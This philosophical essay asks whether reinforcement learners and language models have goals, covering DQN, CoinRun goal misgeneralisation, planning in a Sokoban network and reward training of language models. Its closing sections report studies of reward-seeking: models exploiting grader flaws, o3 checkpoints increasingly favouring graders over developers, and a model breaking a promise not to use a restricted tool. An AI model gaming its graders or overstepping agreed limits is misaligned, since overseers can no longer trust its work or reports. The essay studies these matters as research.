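Dretske, in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), denied that a machine could be genuinely intelligent. He reasoned that intelligence must be a product of learning and that artificial intelligence cannot be. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in artificial neural networks in *Explaining Behavior*.

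A 1993 reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, distinguishes acquiring a state from the state coming to represent something. An engineer could install a state that represents nothing yet but is bound to represent something once the machine starts interacting with its surroundings. Dretske's rat is fairly similar, because C was in its visual system before training and only C's function was new.

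### A classifier and a game player

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigns each category a probability for a given image, and the training program adjusts the network's connections to make the correct label more probable. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network occurs with pictures of pandas and makes it answer "panda". The pattern gained control of the answer because it was correlated with pandas, just as C gained control of the rat's paw because it indicated the light. Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for acting on a belief. But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying images, but a thing can have a function without pursuing a goal, as a heart does.

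Dretske could reply that AlexNet has a belief without a desire, since nothing in it works like the rat's hunger. That reply may deny desires to too many systems, because many that learn from reward have nothing like hunger either.

One of these is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It receives the pixels on the screen and any change in the score, and it chooses joystick moves without being told which are correct. Suppose moving left earns 1 point and leads to no more, while moving right earns nothing but leads to a place where the next move earns 10. DQN learns that the later move is worth 10. Temporal-difference learning then uses that value to update the value of moving right, which becomes 9 with a discount of 0.9. DQN therefore learns to move right, even though moving left earns more points immediately.

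AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would ignore such an effect anyway. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend on which input it receives, and they came to do so through a process in which learning plays a part.
2. Information about how its outputs change its later inputs influences this process, and the process has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

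According to theories like Shea's, which count learning from feedback as a source of functions, both kinds of training give functions to a system's parts. A goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system acts, encounters the results and acts again. On this view, learning gives a system a goal only if the second condition also holds.

Butlin applies the test to several other systems:

| System | Does it have goals? | Reason |
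|---|---|---|
| DQN after engineers stop its training | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |
| A learner that builds a model of its environment and looks several steps ahead | Yes | It chooses moves for the rewards they make available later |
| A learner that averages the total reward that has followed each move | Yes | Where a move leads affects the total, even if the system never represents where that is |
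| A planner that gets its model from a programmer | No | It hasn't learned anything |
| A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best (a "bandit problem") | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| An imitator trained on examples of an agent's moves | No | Its training ignores the later effects of a move |
| A language model trained only to predict the next word | No | During training, its guesses don't affect the text it receives next |

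The verdict on bandit problems nearly excludes Dretske's rat, because pressing the lever doesn't affect when the light comes on. But a press puts a pellet in the tray, which changes what the rat finds when it goes there. If the pellet went straight into the rat's mouth, the rat would face something like a bandit problem, although its brain could still learn longer sequences.

The imitator is a harder case, since it could make the same moves as DQN. Butlin answers that later rewards explain why DQN makes a move, but they explain the imitator's move only through the examples it copied. He accepts that, for similar reasons, Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first. His view has the same drawback in both cases. If DQN has stopped learning, knowing that it has a goal and that the imitator doesn't won't help anyone predict their next moves. If both keep learning, their moves may differ after the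 game changes, because DQN can adjust to the new scores, whereas the imitator needs new examples.

The verdict on planners also seems too strict. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. A planner with a ready-made model searches ahead in the same way, and differs only in where its model came from.

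### Goals, habits and expectations

Butlin doesn't claim that DQN has "a goal in mind", or that it acts in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. If engineers stopped DQN's training and then changed the game so that it lost points for an object it used to collect, it would keep collecting the object, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food that has lost its value.

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, would not call this a goal. In his view, reinforcement produces rules in which a condition triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. The rule gets stronger when the result matches the expectation. For example, a driver who brakes automatically expects the car to slow down, but the situation, not this expectation, triggers the braking. Castelfranchi calls such expectations "proto-goals". With a true goal, someone first compares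 the goal with the world, finds a mismatch and then looks for an action that would remove it.

He thinks people often mistake the first kind of behaviour for the second. If an anxious man avoids parties, his relief at staying home may keep him avoiding them, and he may even expect that relief without aiming at it. Similarly, people usually treat others fairly because they want to be fair, although escaping guilt may also reinforce what they do. If this is right, what reinforces an action can differ from its aim.

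DQN fits Castelfranchi's three-part rule fairly well, since each situation calls up a move and an estimate of future reward. So he and Butlin partly disagree about the word "goal". Castelfranchi's usage usefully distinguishes the overtrained rat from the rat that stops pressing when its food becomes nauseating. But a thermostat also compares a setting with the room's temperature and acts on the difference, so such a comparison can't be enough for a goal. Butlin excludes the thermostat by requiring learning.

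### Is reward the goal?

If DQN has a goal, the obvious candidate is reward. Haas quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which treats an agent's goals as nothing more than maximising its expected total reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that seeing your friends will be fun. These thoughts are about pizza, shops and friends, so strengthening them doesn't make you seek reward.

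Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reinforce it each time it puts rubbish in a bin. One day the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has strengthened only its tendencies to find rubbish and bin it, so it has no reason to seek further reinforcement. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button and stop tidying up.

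Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without making them want it, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim. He adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded place is always the only red object, a system that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

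This last argument also works against Turner's conclusion, because it implies that training doesn't favour binned rubbish over reward either. This is the content form of the circularity worry again. Turner must also assume that the robot already responds to rubbish when training starts and has no idea of reward until later, which is plausible for a robot that starts from nothing. But he allowed that someone who already thinks about how rewarding the pizza will be could come to seek reward. He also said he had not analysed systems that start out as language models, whose training text is full of discussions of reward.

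Part of the dispute comes from using "goal" for two things. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state. In DQN, the score is the success metric, because learning uses it to adjust the system. A target state is what the system steers towards when it acts, which can differ from the success metric.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such a difference in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

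The agent did pick up many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is small enough that the trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain it.

Varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had met the coin only in the last fifth of a level learned to find it anywhere. But as with Stich's rat, the extra training produces a different agent, so it doesn't reveal what the first one was pursuing.

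It is also unclear whether the first agent was trying to reach the end of the level. One part of it chose moves, and another estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. If the agent had followed its estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

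The coin supplied the reward, but the agent expected the most reward at the wall, and it moved right regardless of either. Theories that tie desire to the reward system would disagree about what the agent wanted. Arpaly and Schroeder emphasise received reward, which favours the coin, while Pober emphasises expected reward, which favours the wall. If a desire is a disposition to act, the agent wanted to go right.

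Dretske's theory also favours the coin as the object of the agent's desire, since the coin was the reinforcer, but this is awkward because the agent ran past coins. His defender can say that the training program, not a state of the agent like hunger, made coins reinforcing, so there was no D for learning to recruit. On that reading the agent had no pure desire, which is believable but means giving up on explaining this agent's goal by what reinforced it.

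In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys seems to have changed from a means into an end, as may have happened with Ben's interest in the Blue Jackets. But a habit of collecting keys could also have persisted after they lost their use.

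### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Behaviour alone does not show what is happening inside such agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network's designers did not give it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It learned from reward over 250 million steps of play.

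Bush and colleagues guessed that the network tracked two things for each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers to predict these from the network's internal activity. The classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes to abandon a route that wouldn't work.

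The researchers then altered the plans. In one set of levels, the network could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They changed its internal activity to represent that it would never step on the short path and would set off along the long one. Depending on which of its three layers they changed, it solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Making it push a box the long way round worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

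These states therefore carry information and control movement, as Dretske's account requires. The account also requires that they gained control because of the information they carried, and the evidence for this is less direct. Bush and colleagues checked the network after every million steps of early training and found that it began to benefit from extra computing time only as the plans became readable. We would expect this if training had put the plans to use because they were accurate, but there could be other explanations.

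The network also differs from Dretske's rat in that its plans did not exist before training, so training had to create them as well as give them control over the network's behavior. The plans are about what it is going to do, so they are more like intentions than like a belief that a light is on.

Still, this is a good reply to part of Ludwig's objection that reinforcement can't give a state a flexible role. How the network handles a box depends on where it represents the other boxes as going, and it could adapt when walls appeared and disappeared, which never happened in training. Nobody built this flexibility in by hand, although the network's grid-like layout probably helped. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they don't know whether networks in general learn to plan.

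### Language models after prediction

A language model trained only to predict text can still represent goals. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), predicting what someone will write next can involve modelling that person's beliefs, desires and intentions. But modelling a desire doesn't require having it, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer wants without wanting to kill anyone. Butlin denied in 2022 that such models were agents. He said that for a model to become one, its outputs would have to affect its later inputs during training, and it would need a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

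Both things have since become common. By the time of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), the main way to improve language models' reasoning was to reward them for answers that a program can check. The model writes a long text, in which each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the result. Developers also train models on tasks with many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. In these tasks, the model has to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. By Butlin's criterion, models trained like this are agents and have goals in his minimal sense.

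Butlin had already moved some way towards this in "The Agency in Language Agents" (2024). *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from the Sorbonne, summarises his verdicts. A basic chatbot is a borderline case, because it may or may not learn systematically from the text in front of it. A chatbot trained on human ratings is an agent, though its training rewards only single replies, not whole conversations. Language agents put a language model inside a program that has a memory and repeatedly asks the model what to do next. Butlin was most confident about language agents that also evaluate their own attempts and use the results to do better.

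Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that reward training could make certain models much better at mathematics even when the rewards had no correlation, or a negative one, with correct answers. Such rewards can't have taught the models which steps lead to correct answers. More likely, training brought out abilities they already had from predicting text. A model's success after reward training is therefore not enough to show that it learned to pursue what its trainers rewarded, and each case has to be checked separately.

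Butlin also requires more of a desire than of a goal. According to the slides, he thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and that a creature must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them cohere. Warren Quinn's imagined man who turns on radios for no reason lacks this coherence. In 2024 Butlin doubted that language agents met either condition, because their underlying models had learned to predict text and designers had simply given the agents a list of goals.

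In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more willing to speak of desires. They point out that a language agent stores its goals in ordinary sentences, plans how to achieve them given its beliefs, and changes those plans as needed. People can predict what it will do in much the same way they predict each other.

Training models by reward on tasks strengthens the case that they meet Butlin's first condition. If training keeps whatever makes a model good at achieving the aim stated in its instructions, then finding means to a stated end is now one of the model's functions, not just a by-product of predicting text. His second condition is harder to meet. Shea likewise holds in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position*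 that we shouldn't presume that agents built on language models can sustain coherent goals, even with aids such as an external memory. A shared reward signal might make a model's aims more coherent during training, but afterwards its goal for a given task usually comes from whoever writes the instructions.

### Changing what a model believes about reward

Unlike Turner's robot, a language model may have thoughts of reward when its training begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about the grader (the program or model that scores their outputs). They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's texts implied that graders reward one way of writing a piece of code, while the developer's leadership prefers another. The second copy's texts reversed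 these preferences. Both copies then wrote code.

If the first copy used the first style 70% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points. A model that ignored graders and served the developer would show a negative gap. To check the test, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

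They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reward training, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while comparisons between other authorities stayed close to zero. In a second experiment, a model had promised not to use a restricted tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task, while the early version depended on this much less.

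This is better evidence of something like belief and desire than the coin agent provides. Heyes and Dickinson required that an action depend on a belief about its effects, and here changing such a belief changed what the model did. It doesn't make the model a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which would have to prefer reward to completing its task when it could have only one. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

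Their method changes the model's beliefs, whereas outcome devaluation changes the value of an outcome. The equivalent test for a language model would convince it that the grade no longer mattered, without changing its beliefs about what the grader prefers. If the model kept pleasing the grader, it would resemble the overtrained rat.
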